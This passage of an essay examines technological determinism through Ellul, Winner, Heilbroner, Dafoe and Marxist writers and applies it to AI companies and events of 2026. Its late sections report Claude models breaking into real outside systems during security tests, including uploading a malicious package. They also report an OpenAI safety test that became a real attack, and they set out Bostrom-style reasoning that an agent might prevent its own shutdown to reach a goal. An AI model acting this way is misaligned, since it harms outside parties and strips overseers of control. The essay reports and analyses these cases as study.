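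In Sweden, Volvo changed its machinery without a change of owners. In 1974 it opened a car plant at Kalmar without a conventional assembly line, where teams of workers put together whole sections of a car on battery-powered carriers. Volvo had been losing workers who hated the line and could easily find other jobs. It closed the plant in 1994, after a recession had cut its sales and unemployment had risen sharply. A single company's decisions have many causes too, but the workers' power to leave seems to have affected the design at Kalmar more than any change of owner affected design in the Soviet Union.

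## Can technology run on without anyone willing it?

American companies built giant steelworks because larger plants made cheaper steel and earned them more money. Soviet planners copied those plants because they expected a war. Giant steelworks could spread without anyone in either country wanting a world full of them. If technology usually spreads this way, it can seem to have a will of its own even though people make every decision for ordinary reasons.

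### Heilbroner and the market

The American economist Robert Heilbroner made a similar argument in *Do Machines Make History?* (1967), ten years before Winner's book. He takes Marx's line about the hand-mill and the steam-mill and asks whether technology develops in a fixed order. He thinks it does, along "one and only one grand avenue". His evidence is that different people often make the same invention at about the same time, that technology makes no sudden leaps (nobody was experimenting with electricity in 1500), and that scientists can usually say in general terms what will be possible in twenty-five years.

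He explains the order by two limits. People can't apply knowledge they don't yet have, and they can't build what their industries can't make. Hero of Alexandria made a steam-driven toy in antiquity, but an engine that did useful work needed large, accurate iron cylinders. James Watt and his partner Matthew Boulton still had trouble getting the piston to fit.

Because of these limits, some inventions have to wait for others, but technology could still develop along more than one path. Heilbroner calls his evidence suggestive and admits it proves nothing, yet he also says that a society can't reach one stage without going through the one before. But a society can skip a stage if another society has already been through it, as when millions of people in Kenya got a mobile phone without ever having had a landline.

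The end of the article matters more for the autonomy thesis. Heilbroner argues that until markets and private property became widespread, no institution steadily pushed people to improve production. Once firms depended on sales, they adopted improvements that were profitable, and governments that believed in laissez-faire did little to soften the results. Technology then took on the character of an "impersonal diffuse 'force'". For example, a hand-loom weaver whose trade collapsed could not have named anyone who had decided that it should.

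Heilbroner concludes that technological determinism is a problem of one historical period, "high capitalism and low socialism", in which technical change has broken loose and the means of guiding it are still rudimentary. In effect he accepts much of Ellul's description, but Ellul thought that nobody could guide technique once it had become autonomous, while Heilbroner expected the problem to last only until the public gained much more control over technology. He was too hopeful about the timing. In 1967 he thought that society's surrender to market forces was already waning, but about ten years later the American and British governments began to deregulate.

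### Dafoe and rivalry

The market can't be the whole explanation, because armies also adopt new machines. The political scientist Allan Dafoe, who later joined Google DeepMind, proposed a more general mechanism in "On Technological Determinism" (2015). Societies compete for wealth and military power. Those that adopt an effective technology, along with the institutions that make it work, tend to grow, defeat their neighbours, or be copied by others, while those that refuse tend to decline or give in. Dafoe calls this military-economic adaptationism.

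He thinks determinists and their critics often study technology at different scales. A historian who spends years in one firm's archives will find choices everywhere, as Noble did at General Electric. Someone who compares fifty countries over two centuries will find railways, rifles and electricity in nearly all of them, including some whose rulers disliked all three.

States are seldom destroyed for having the wrong technology. Technologies spread mostly because governments copy what they fear, as Japan's did when it resumed making guns, and they may be wrong about what a rival is doing. The historian G. Pascal Zachary retells the best-known case in Technology and Society's *Is the AI “Revolution” the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* (2026). In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter, mostly written by the physicist Leo Szilard, which told President Roosevelt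 that a uranium bomb might soon be possible and hinted at German interest. Roosevelt's government eventually launched the Manhattan Project to beat Germany to the bomb, but Germany never mounted a sustained effort to build one.

### A method that spreads by itself

To illustrate the mechanism, suppose an industry produces 1,000 tons of goods a year. Firms using a new method produce 50 tons, or 5 per cent, and the rest produce 950. The method lets its users grow 10 per cent a year faster than the others. No firm ever switches methods, and nobody has an opinion about what the industry should look like.

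The odds of adoption are the users' output divided by everybody else's. They start at 50 to 950, or 1 to 19, and multiply by 1.1 each year. The industry's overall growth rate doesn't affect them, because the growth that both groups share cancels out. The users have half the industry when the odds reach 1. That requires a 19-fold increase, which takes ln 19 / ln 1.1 = 2.944 / 0.0953, or about 31 years.

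For a long time hardly anyone would notice. The share is 12 per cent after ten years and 26 per cent after twenty. Thirty-one years after the halfway point, it is 95 per cent, and an observer might well say the method had been unstoppable.

If a law removes the advantage at the start, perhaps by taxing away the gain, the share stays at 5 per cent. If the law comes in after twenty years, the share stays at 26 per cent. A law that only cuts the advantage from 10 per cent to 2 per cent doesn't stop the spread, but the share then takes about 149 years to reach half, instead of 31.

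A law that covers only part of the industry is much less effective. If a strict law binds half the users and leaves the other half free, the free half keeps growing, and the method reaches half the industry after 38 years instead of 31.

### Three names for the driver

Ellul would say that the method drives its own spread because it is more efficient, and that the firms are only the means. He would add that the real spread would be faster, because the other managers would see the figures and switch. He would also doubt that the law could last, since the officials who enforce it want an efficient industry too.

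A Marxist would say the cause is profit. The extra 10 per cent is money that owners have reinvested, so a method that halved accidents without raising profits would stay at 5 per cent. The winning method might even do harm, because a dye works that saves money by emptying its vats into the river grows as fast as one that saves the same sum with a better boiler.

Dafoe would say that technology is driven by competition between rivals, of which the market is one kind. States building armies face the same calculation as firms producing goods, even though nothing is being sold.

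The calculation doesn't show which of the three is right, because all three can accept the factor of 1.1. They disagree about where it comes from, and therefore about who could change it. Cases where their explanations imply different outcomes are more useful. Achaogen's antibiotic worked but the company went bankrupt, which favours the Marxist over Ellul. Soviet tank factories multiplied without private profit, which favours Dafoe over any Marxism that looks only at profit.

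Biological weapons are a more awkward case. The United States renounced them in 1969, and a treaty banning them opened for signature in 1972. The Soviet government signed it and then secretly enlarged its programme. The Americans seem to have lost nothing by giving up the weapons, probably because generals had little use for a weapon that could drift back over their own troops. One country can keep a rule by itself when breaking it would bring little advantage. Dafoe would expect countries to behave as the Soviet Union did when nobody can check whether a rival is cheating.

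### Momentum

Rivalry better explains why people adopt a technology than why they keep it after the rivalry ends. When the physicist Joseph Rotblat learned late in 1944 that Germany had given up on a bomb, he left the Manhattan Project, but almost all his colleagues stayed.

In *Networks of Power* (1983), the American historian Thomas Hughes calls what carries such projects along *technological momentum* (summarised in *Thomas Hughes on electric power as a sociotechnical system*, 2020). Once people have built a large system, engineers have learned its methods, factories have tooled up to make its parts, and banks have lent against it. All of them have reasons to keep it going, and other paths become much harder to take.

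Hughes did not think the path was inevitable from the start. Thomas Edison built his business on direct current, but the industry eventually chose alternating current, though either might have worked with enough effort. Cities also built different systems from the same equipment. His *From Deterministic Dynamos to Seamless-Web Systems* (1991) compares Chicago, supplied by a few large power stations, with greater London, which early in the twentieth century had 65 electrical utilities, 49 types of supply system and 10 different frequencies. A Londoner might use different kinds of electricity to make toast, light an office and read at home.

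British engineers were as good as any. The difference came from Parliament, whose laws from 1882 onwards kept each company within old local boundaries. Local councils wanted to regulate the companies or buy them, and could not do so if the wires ran into the next parish. The engineers complained that the boundaries were "mostly of medieval ecclesiastical origin". Local politics overruled the more efficient design for about forty years, which is hard to reconcile with a theory in which technique tolerates no judgement from outside. Londoners paid high prices for power as a result, and the city's industry grew more slowly than Chicago's. In 1926 Parliament set up a central board to build a national grid.

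Hughes's clearest example of momentum comes from Germany, in a 1969 article. Before the First World War the chemical firm BASF had learned to make ammonia by combining hydrogen and nitrogen at high pressure. After the war it had skilled engineers and costly plant that it did not want to leave idle, so it used them to make methanol and then petrol from coal, which cost far more than imported petrol. In December 1933 its successor, IG Farben, signed a contract in which Hitler's government guaranteed the price. The company's managers were looking for something their equipment could do, much as NASA's leaders were in Winner's account. No competitor had forced them into synthetic petrol.

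A Marxist can easily accept this, since owners naturally protect what they have invested. Ellul could accept it too, but momentum is a weaker claim than autonomy, because one can list the people and debts that produce it. Momentum also grows as a system ages, so a society has more choice early on. *Momentum*, an introduction to the concept, goes too far in describing a system as tending to continue in the same direction "indefinitely" after the basic decisions. *Reconfiguration, Contestation, and Decline*, by Sovacool, Lovell and Ting, adds later phases to those Hughes described, in which people rearrange a mature system, fight over it or let it shrink. Britain, for example, opened a coal-fired public power station in London in 1882 and closed its last coal-fired station in 2024.

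### What the heads of the AI companies say

Heads of the leading AI companies often describe their industry in terms similar to Heilbroner's. In May 2015 Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he thought, "it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first". Altman and Musk helped found OpenAI that December.

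Dario Amodei, who left OpenAI and co-founded its rival Anthropic, wrote in "The Urgency of Interpretability" (2025) that progress in AI was "driven by forces too powerful to stop", but that people could still choose the order in which they built things and how they used them. In a January 2026 essay he attributed these forces to rivalry, arguing that if one company stopped, others would make the same advances almost as fast, and if every company in the democracies stopped, authoritarian governments would carry on. The same month Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said he would favour a pause if every other company and country joined it.

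Hassabis was in much the same position as the Staffordshire potters who asked Parliament for a law to bind them all. Altman similarly suggested to a Senate committee in May 2023 that the government should license the most powerful models. Two years later he told senators that having to get official approval before releasing a model would be disastrous for America's lead. He now had China in mind, and an American law would not bind Chinese companies.

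These statements deserve some suspicion. If the public believes that nobody can stop, that suits the people who might otherwise have to, and Melman would have asked who was making the decisions. But the leaders may believe what they say, and then their belief helps keep the race going. Altman feared that Google would win, so he started another competitor. Amodei was worried about OpenAI and did the same. Each new company gave the others one more reason to hurry, as Einstein's letter did for the Americans.

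### Who steered AI in 2026?

Four events of 2026 help test the three accounts. Ellul died in 1994, and neither Dafoe's article nor any Marxist classic mentions the companies involved, so the forecasts have to be inferred from each account's general claims. Hindsight makes it easy to read a theory too generously, and some of the forecasts are poor.

Ellul expected the state to take up every useful technique and let only technique limit it. So before June, he would have predicted that the American government would use the best AI models and not get in their way. A simple Marxist forecast would have been that the government would look after the companies, whose investors were among the richest people in the country. Dafoe's account suggests that a government afraid of foreign rivals would care most about who could get access to the models.

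On 12 June the US Commerce Department used export controls, the rules on sending sensitive goods and knowledge abroad, to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. The models became available again on 1 July. Lawfare, a website on law and national security, recounts this in "The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System" (October 2026). OpenAI also limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

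The simple Marxist forecast did badly here, since the government had hurt a leading American company. A Marxist can answer that the state protects the owning class as a whole, sometimes against one of its members, but that answer would have fitted just as well if the government had done nothing. Dafoe's account did best, because the officials used a law about foreign rivals. Ellul was right that the state would want to control such a technique, but one department took two of the world's most advanced products off the market for nineteen days, so someone evidently can steer the release of a model. The order did not, however, reduce any company's reasons for building the next one.

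OpenAI's pauses are a better test of the companies themselves. Ellul would have expected engineers to treat a model's dangerous behaviour as a fault, stop for as long as the fix took, and fix it with more technique. A Marxist would have expected a company to stop only when an accident threatened to cost more than the delay. On Dafoe's account, the company's rivals would not stop with it.

In July, one of OpenAI's safety tests turned into a real attack on Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models. On 18 August the company announced that it had stopped reinforcement learning, one kind of training, for two weeks on the newest models it meant to release. Its largest planned run stayed on hold. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported that it had also moved resources into safety. New monitoring software was to raise an alert within 30 minutes of anything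 worrying. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), staff then have another 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false, or they must halt the run. OpenAI paused again from 20 September to 1 October, this time stopping both training and evaluation of its most capable models, as it explained in "Managing frontier AI risk" (November 2026).

All three forecasts came out roughly right. The remedy was more technique, both pauses were short, and Anthropic said it did not need to slow down, as The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reported. According to the same article, monitoring adds about 20 per cent to the computing cost of the work it covers, and OpenAI said it would not pass this cost on to customers. In the growth model, a company that takes such a precaution alone gives its rivals an advantage, unless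 the precaution saves it from something worse.

The pauses do count against the idea that a company under competitive pressure cannot stop at all. OpenAI was under a good deal of pressure. Liu Xiaojie (2026), in *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*, a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, writes that OpenAI's revenue rose 18 per cent between the first and second quarters, to $6.7 billion, while its operating loss grew from $9.3 billion to $12.3 billion. Anthropic's second-quarter revenue was more than $11.5 billion, and some of OpenAI's shareholders were disappointed. OpenAI paused anyway, so it had more freedom than Marx thought mill-owners had. Liu also mentions sceptics who wondered whether safety might become an excuse for training runs that had gone badly. People outside the company could not easily tell a safety pause from a failed run, so the public had to take the word of those in charge.

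Anthropic's 26 October filing to sell shares to the public bears on who those people are. Ellul thought that technical requirements had left no room for captains of industry, so he would have expected the filing to show power spread among experts and committees. A Marxist would have expected a few owners to keep that power. Dafoe's theory doesn't predict who will hold voting rights, but it implies that those rights won't matter much if rivals are close behind.

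According to Fortune's report on Anthropic's filing, a company owned by the seven co-founders holds a single share that carries 50.1 per cent of the vote on almost everything except the election of directors. A trust whose trustees may not directly hold Anthropic stock elects most of the board. Public shareholders will have almost no say. The founders' control ends if fewer than three of them remain in the holding company for 90 days.

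The Marxist was right and Ellul was wrong on the narrow question of who holds the votes. It is less clear what the founders can do with them. They have protected themselves from shareholders, one source of pressure to grow, but they still need customers and enormous sums for computing, and Amodei says that others would catch up if his company stopped. If he is right, seven people have secured control of a company that they cannot slow down without letting rivals catch up, which is close to what Marx meant by capital personified. Evidence against this would be an occasion when Anthropic gave up a lead for the sake of safety and kept to the decision while its rivals went on.

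Voters on 3 November had a different kind of power. AI needs data centres, which are large and use a great deal of electricity, and local people can object to them. Ellul expected comfort and propaganda to reconcile the public to technique, so he would have predicted that most data centres would be built anyway. A Marxist might have predicted the same because of the money behind them. Dafoe's mechanism implies that some places would refuse and that builders would then go to places that accepted the data centres.

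CNBC counted 41 ballot measures on data centres in 10 states, and voters sided against the industry in nearly all of them (Political Wire, "Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure", November 2026). The industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota. Opponents elsewhere cited utility bills, water use and air pollution. Ellul's forecast plainly failed, and so did the Marxist forecast about money, though Marxists may welcome the result.

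It is too early to judge Dafoe's argument. The growth model suggests caution, since a strict rule over half an industry delayed the halfway point by only seven years, and these votes cover far less than half of the United States. But power and suitable land are scarce, so each refusal may hinder the builders more than the model assumes. London's parishes delayed a more efficient system for decades by guarding their boundaries. Most of the American objections were about living next to a data centre, and a company that pays for its own power station and recycles its water might satisfy many of these voters without changing anything about the AI it runs there.

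### Sanders and the charge of determinism

Bernie Sanders, the senator from Vermont, has done more than any other American politician to connect AI with class. In October 2025 he released a video called "AI could wipe out the working class". He warned that automation might destroy nearly 100 million American jobs in ten years. His staff got the figure by asking ChatGPT which occupations AI could replace, so it is weak evidence. He called for a 32-hour week with no loss of pay, higher taxes on the wealthy and public health insurance for everyone. He said new technology should serve human needs instead of enriching "a small number of multi-billionaires".

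Zachary thinks Sanders's sensible-sounding video is determinist. Sanders says everyone agrees that AI will transform the world, and that the only disagreement is over who will gain and who will lose. In Zachary's view, Sanders treats AI as a force that arrives from outside society, to which people can only adapt. Most scholars of technology hold instead that social groups shape a technology as they develop it. Zachary asks whether Sanders is a victim of false consciousness, Engels's 1893 term for not knowing the real motives behind one's own thinking. Zachary would rather people design a humane "motor" for AI than put up guardrails around it.

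Zachary is right about the remedies in the video. Shorter hours and health insurance would change what happens to workers around the machines and leave the machines as the companies made them, so these remedies go no further than the weak form of the class-power thesis. But the charge of false consciousness goes too far. By Zachary's own summary, Sanders says that a small number of technologists let AI loose, some of them for profit and power, and that no single person is in charge of it. These claims are compatible, because every part of an industry can have an owner while nobody controls the industry's direction.

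Sanders also went beyond adaptation fairly soon. In December 2025 he called for a national moratorium on building data centres, a demand about the pace of AI, and by August 2026 he was threatening action in the Senate, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI slows AI development after rogue agents raise alarms* (2026).

Zachary ends closer to Sanders than he begins. He recommends going back to Winner, and quotes an essay from about 2001 in which Winner complained that scholars of technology had become inward-looking. Winner wrote that their methods were good for reconstructing past choices but "distinctly impotent" on present matters, while nearly everyone outside the universities felt that they were scrambling to keep up. Zachary now suggests taking determinist arguments seriously as an experiment. Dafoe's point about scale explains how both camps can be right. A particular model could have turned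 out differently, as the scholars argue, but a worker in Ohio will still encounter AI whichever company builds it, as Sanders argues.

Of his proposals, the 32-hour week deals most directly with competition. A single firm that adopted it would lose ground every year to firms that did not. A law binding every American firm would remove that disadvantage at home, but foreign firms would still have an advantage, so the law would be much easier to sustain for hospital porters, who have to work on site, than for programmers.

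## Is an AI that escapes control what Ellul and Winner feared?

A 32-hour week would help people whose employers use AI to cut jobs, but it would do nothing about an AI system that ignores its operators, which many AI researchers fear more than job losses. Winner touched on that possibility in 1977, though he was mainly interested in why people kept telling stories about disobedient machines.

Near the end of *Colossus*, the computer tells the people plotting to disarm it that their efforts have amused it, but the game has gone on long enough. Winner treated the computer's life as human life that people had transferred to the machine, so he did not ask whether anyone could build such a computer.

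One of his illustrations is Kurt Vonnegut's novel *Player Piano* (1952). Technicians record the movements of a machinist, Rudy Hertz, and store them in a computer that can then do his job. Rudy is proud that they chose him out of thousands. Later, in a bar, he puts a coin in a player piano and says that you can almost see a ghost at the keys. Vonnegut had worked in General Electric's publicity office in the late 1940s, when the company's engineers were developing record-playback.

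The idea fits today's AI better than it fitted any computer of 1977. Companies train language models on vast amounts of text that people wrote for one another, then pay more people to rate the answers. When a chatbot consoles a widow, it uses phrases that thousands of people have used to console others. But we can't predict what the machine will do just from knowing where its abilities come from. A system made entirely of human activity can still behave in ways that no human intended, as stock markets sometimes do.

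### Who answers for a program nobody understands?

In his chapter on responsibility, Winner discusses a disagreement between two computer scientists. Arthur Samuel, who had written a program that learned to play checkers, argued that reliable computers do only what people instruct them to do. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, replied that a programmer can set up an evolving program whose limits he does not understand. In that case, Minsky argued, the programmer would not fully know the results and would not deserve full responsibility or credit for them.

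Winner suspected that Minsky was thinking mostly of who gets credit for a program's brilliant games of checkers. He asked what would stop such a program from developing "a lethal edge". The programmer couldn't stop it because he didn't understand the program, and by Minsky's reasoning nobody could hold him fully responsible for the damage.

Automated warfare had already raised the same difficulty. American forces in Indochina used electronic sensors to find targets, and a seismic detector could not distinguish a truck full of arms from a school bus. The operator might be in an air-conditioned trailer hundreds of miles away. A retired general who had taken part in war games noticed that officers whose weapons killed from a distance were more willing to call for enormous firepower. Winner concluded that complicated systems are "vast webs of extenuating circumstances", in which everybody has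 an excuse. He therefore doubted that ethics courses for engineers would achieve much if their employers gave them no chance to act responsibly.

Minsky's inference is weak, though, because ignorance of what a thing will do is often a reason to hold its owner more responsible. In the 1860s English judges heard the case of John Rylands, a Lancashire mill-owner whose new reservoir had burst through old mine workings and flooded a neighbour's colliery. Rylands had hired competent contractors and knew nothing of the workings. The judges made him pay anyway, because anyone who keeps something dangerous on his land must answer for the damage if it escapes. Legislators could apply the same rule to AI companies. It would settle who pays for the damage, but Winner wanted more than that, since compensation does not help people who have been killed.

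### Is technology already out of control?

The best-known modern version of the fear comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In *Superintelligence* (2014) he argues that a machine much more intelligent than people would have the kind of advantage over us that we have over other animals. It could harm us without hating us. For example, a machine with the goal of making as many paper clips as possible might turn the whole planet into a factory for them. Bostrom wants researchers to work out well beforehand how to confine such a machine and give it human values. The Center for AI Safety, an American research organisation, issues similar warnings about "rogue" AI.

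Heystee's *Jacques Ellul, AI, and the Autonomy of Technique* (2023) argues that these warnings come too late because technology is already out of control. Heystee calls something out of control when it acts against human interests or purposes and people have no obvious way to bring it back in line with them. Heystee argues that Ellul's technological society fits this description because it pursues efficiency rather than ends that people have chosen. Technique trains people to want what it offers instead of fighting its makers, so "rogue" would be the wrong word for it.

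If this is right, Bostrom and the Center look for the danger in the wrong place. They focus on a particular machine that somebody could lock up or reprogram, but the drive for efficiency runs through schools, offices and hospitals, and nobody can switch it off. They assume that people can still take the good parts of AI and leave the bad. They also put the loss of control in the future, which encourages people to believe that we are in control now.

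Heystee supports the point about good and bad parts with Ellul's claim that nobody could have had nuclear power without first developing the atomic bomb. But Enrico Fermi's team started the first reactor in Chicago in December 1942, more than two years before the first bomb test, and Canada has generated nuclear electricity since 1962 without building its own bomb. The American government gave the bomb priority over power stations because it was at war. Heystee also attributes image-recognition and language software to the need to process ever more data, rather than to curiosity or financial incentives. But companies such as Google had collected much of the data to sell advertising.

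Bostrom is also closer to Ellul than this criticism implies. He argues in the same book that, unless research effectively stops, people will eventually develop every important capability that is technically possible. Unlike Ellul, he thinks people can change the order in which technologies arrive, and he wants to speed up protective ones and slow down dangerous ones. Amodei similarly thinks that people can steer AI without stopping it. As Heystee acknowledges, the Center for AI Safety also expects competition to push developers into neglecting safety.

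Heystee's definition also requires that technology act against human interests or purposes, while most of Ellul's argument shows only that nobody chose its direction. Nobody chose the direction of the English language, and it serves its speakers well enough. Some technical changes do harm people who cannot stop them, as the tomato harvester harmed farmworkers. But the growers who stayed in business did well out of it, so the phrase "human interests" obscures conflicts between people.

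If Heystee is right all the same, Bostrom's danger would be greater, because a society that cannot refuse an efficient machine is more likely to build a deadly one. It would also be a different sort of danger, because nobody could correct a mistake that had killed everyone. Londoners put up with a bad electricity supply for about forty years, but they were able to replace it. Heystee does not dismiss Bostrom's scenario and defers to the experts on how likely it is, but complains that talk of a future catastrophe distracts people from their present condition.

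### Does the story of the robot hide the system?

The French writer Gabriel Azaïs thinks the story does more than distract. *Artificial Intelligence, or the End of Technics* (Azaïs, 2025) starts from two public statements made in 2023. One was an open letter calling for a six-month pause in AI research, which asked whether we should develop minds that might "eventually outnumber, outsmart, obsolete, and replace us". The other put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Azaïs finds it unprecedented that people developing a technology should spread a myth in which it threatens to destroy humanity.

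On his account, the myth turns a present fact, that people depend on a technical system nobody directs, into a fantasy about a future machine. Ellul had given a similar warning in *The Technological System*, telling readers to look for technology's independent movement in the way it grows, not in an "uprising of the robots". He also thought that frightening fiction calms people, because real technology looks so mild by comparison that they accept it with relief.

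Azaïs argues that AI makes people behave like machines more than it replaces them. Trading programs help produce the prices they predict, and people learn to present themselves to institutions as data. A job applicant who rewrites a CV to get past an employer's screening software is doing something similar.

He also argues that a technique is a way of getting a result, so a machine that had escaped human purposes would no longer be a technique. This helps to separate Ellul's fear from Bostrom's. On Ellul's terms, an AI that disobeys is a faulty tool, and engineers will try to repair it, as OpenAI's did during its pauses. Ellul had more reason to fear the repaired version, because a perfectly obedient AI could run the smooth, popular, universal police surveillance that he predicted in 1954.

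In *Existential Risk Narratives about AI Do Not Distract from Its Immediate Harms* (2025), Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested whether warnings about rogue AI distract people from its present harms. In three experiments with more than 10,000 people, some participants read headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat, and others read about present problems or benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about harms such as bias and misinformation. Experiments that last a few minutes cannot rule out that a myth forms over decades, which is what Azaïs has in mind. Still, the Americans who voted against data centres in November 2026 did so because of electricity bills and water, after years of hearing about superintelligence.

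Azaïs also dismisses "alignment", the effort to make AI systems do what people intend. He finds it contradictory to build tools too powerful to understand and then expect to govern them by rules. Governing them may prove impossible, but the goal is not contradictory. Farmers controlled horses for thousands of years through breeding, training and fences without understanding how a horse's brain worked, and a horse that bolted could do only limited damage.

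### When institutions stop needing people

People could lose control to AI without any machine disobeying. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how this might happen, and its account has much in common with reverse adaptation.

Winner and Kulveit and colleagues both begin with institutions that serve people more or less well. In Winner's account, customers and voters are supposed to tell the institutions what to do. Kulveit and colleagues think these instructions are the less important safeguard, and that economies, cultures and states have mostly suited people because they needed people to run. A customer can buy a cup of coffee because farmers, drivers and baristas want wages, and because the customer earns wages too. Consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of the American economy, and workers have received about 60 per cent of its income for over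 a century. States have needed taxpayers, soldiers and educated workers, which gave rulers a reason to build schools and extend political rights.

In both accounts, the people who run institutions change them for ordinary reasons. Winner's managers want to avoid surprises, while those in *Gradual Disempowerment* want to keep up with their rivals. A firm that lets AI choose suppliers and investments may beat one that waits for people to check each decision. Companies can make as many copies of an AI worker as they can afford to run, and it needs no sleep, minimum wage or pension. Once people expect machines to take over a skill, fewer learn it, which makes the machines more necessary.

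Winner's organisations lobby, advertise and announce crises because they still need their customers' money and the legislature's votes, but Kulveit and colleagues describe a world in which that need disappears. Firms would have little reason to make things for people who no longer earned much, and a government that lived on taxes from AI companies would have little reason to listen to its citizens. Under reverse adaptation, institutions work hard to change what people want, whereas in the world Kulveit and colleagues describe they could ignore it. Winner comes closest to this idea when he quotes Forster's story, in which a young man says of the Machine that "if it could work without us, it would let us die".

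A simple calculation shows why people might not notice. Suppose an economy produces 100 units a year and workers receive 60 of them. AI then triples output to 300, while the workers' share falls from 60 to 20 per cent. They still receive 60 units, so they are no poorer, but businesses have less reason to produce what they want. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. Their term for when people struggle to meet basic needs is absolute disempowerment. If the workers' share falls to 5 per cent, they receive only 15 units, and they may also have to bid against data centres for land and energy.

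Governments might tax the companies and share out the proceeds. But according to the paper, the companies would use their growing wealth to influence governments and public opinion, so people who lost control in one area would find it harder to keep it in the others.

Oil provides some evidence, since a government with enough oil can fund itself without taxing its people much. The political scientist Michael Ross compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and found that oil exporters tended to be less democratic. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo later followed countries over a longer period and found no such effect. Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and has remained one. So a state that needs its people less does not always stop listening to them, and the institutions in place when the money arrives seem to matter a great deal. But Norway's oil revenue never made Norwegian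 workers unnecessary, so the comparison with AI may understate the risk.

Another objection is that people would fight back. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička 2026) describes gradual disempowerment as a technologically deterministic story in which every feedback loop makes matters worse and society slides towards disaster without serious opposition. Jedlička, a philosopher in Prague, cites Winner for the idea that technology develops more or less autonomously, which is a little unfair to Winner, who thought "determinism" too strong a word. Jedlička recalls the Luddites and the farm labourers who smashed threshing machines in the 1830s, and expects AI to divide people into those who depend on the industry and those it has pushed aside. He thinks the conflict might even come before the technology, because people act on what they expect. He calls such a break a "social singularity".

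Resistance is likely, but it may not succeed. The British government sent troops against the Luddites, and Jedlička grants that the Luddites' direct impact was short-lived. American screenwriters did better in 2023, when a 148-day strike won them limits on how studios could use AI. The studios gave way because they still needed scripts. Kulveit and colleagues would predict this, since a strike works only against an employer who needs the strikers. The objection therefore improves their account without refuting it. People can change the outcome, but they have far more power to do so while institutions still depend on them.

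### A machine with a goal

Ellul and Winner would recognise gradual disempowerment, because it involves no disobedience. AI agents raise a problem that neither had to face. An agent is a program that receives a goal, chooses its own steps, checks the results and tries something else if a step fails. Winner explained that the steering problem he described did not mean that "the car literally drives itself", but driverless taxis now carry passengers in several American cities.

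Neither technique nor capital pursues a goal in this way, since each is the combined effect of what many people do. If a government restricts a technique, the technique cannot notice the restriction and look for a way around it, although people who profit from the technique may. An AI agent could do this itself. If somebody tries to shut it down before it reaches its goal, preventing the shutdown may be a step toward that goal. This requires neither malice nor consciousness, as Bostrom's example of an AI that makes paper clips illustrates.

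Anthropic's report "An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents" (September 2026) describes four cases in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. The test instructions described a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the internet. One model uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly, but it found no attempt at concealment.

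Heystee wrote in 2023 that no machine had yet defiantly resisted us in a significant way. The models in these four cases were carrying out tasks that people had set, so they were not rebelling. But unlike a loom or a railway timetable, they could choose their own steps, and they chose some that their operators had not intended and would not have allowed. The cases also support Winner's worry that people can use technology to excuse themselves from responsibility. Whoever wrote the tests could say that the systems were supposed to be closed, and whoever made the connection could point out that they had not chosen the targets.

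Critics could fairly accuse Ellul of reification, but the accusation is much weaker here, because an AI agent really is a thing and one can watch it work towards a goal. Melman's remark that men are captives only of other men is still true of the data centre, which has an owner, but it may not stay true of the AI running inside it.

The closest parallel in Winner's book is the companion that Victor Frankenstein starts to build for his creature. The creature has promised that the pair will leave human society, but Victor realises that the companion has made no such promise and "might refuse to comply with a compact made before her creation". AI companies can similarly write rules before they train a model, but cannot be sure that the finished model will follow them. Victor destroys the companion before she is alive, but a company that has spent a fortune on a model, with rivals close behind,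 has strong reasons to release it.

### AI as capital's machinery

Marxists pay more attention to those reasons than to the model. In *The Eye of the Master* (2023), the philosopher Matteo Pasquinelli argues that AI imitates the way people organise work more than it imitates the brain. He goes back to the 1790s, when the French engineer Gaspard de Prony needed enormous tables of logarithms. De Prony had a few mathematicians choose the formulas, a second group turn them into simple sums, and sixty or more people with little training do the adding and subtracting. Babbage admired the arrangement and designed a calculating engine to replace the people doing the arithmetic. People had divided the work before anyone designed a machine to do it, as with Marx's envelope machine.

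Pasquinelli sees modern AI as a continuation of this history, in which companies gather what many workers know and build it into a machine that the companies own. In this account, Winner's ghost at the piano is unpaid labour. The argument fits Babbage's engine better than a language model, which can draft a contract, translate a poem and correct a program even though no manager divided those jobs into steps for it. But it explains why writers and artists have gone to court over who may use their work for training.

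Nick Dyer-Witheford, Atle Mikkola Kjøsen and James Steinhoff go further in *Inhuman Power* (2019). They expect AI to become something like electricity or transport, which every firm relies on. They also reject the hope, common in parts of the left, that automation will undermine capitalism by itself. That hope has a basis in Marx's theory of value, since profit should disappear if no workers were left to produce it. They reply that a machine able to do whatever a human worker can do might also create value, so capitalism could continue without people.

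Other Marxists can object that value, for Marx, expresses a relation between people who exchange their work, and that an AI owned by a firm is more like an ox than a wage-worker. This dispute is as much about terminology as about the outcome. If machine-run firms could sell mainly to each other, the people outside would be just as poor whether or not economists called the result value. *Inhuman Power* uses Marx to reach a conclusion very like absolute disempowerment, and both accounts rely on competition to explain the outcome.

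The Marxist view explains why companies build agents and hurry to sell them. It does not so easily explain an agent that harms its owner. McCormick's moulding machines made poor castings, but they did not act outside his control. Employers have often preferred machines to workers because machines do not argue, hold back output or strike. An agent that evades its instructions has no union and, as far as anyone knows, no grievance, but it brings back part of the problem that Braverman described, because employers must again pay for supervision.

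### What people could do about it

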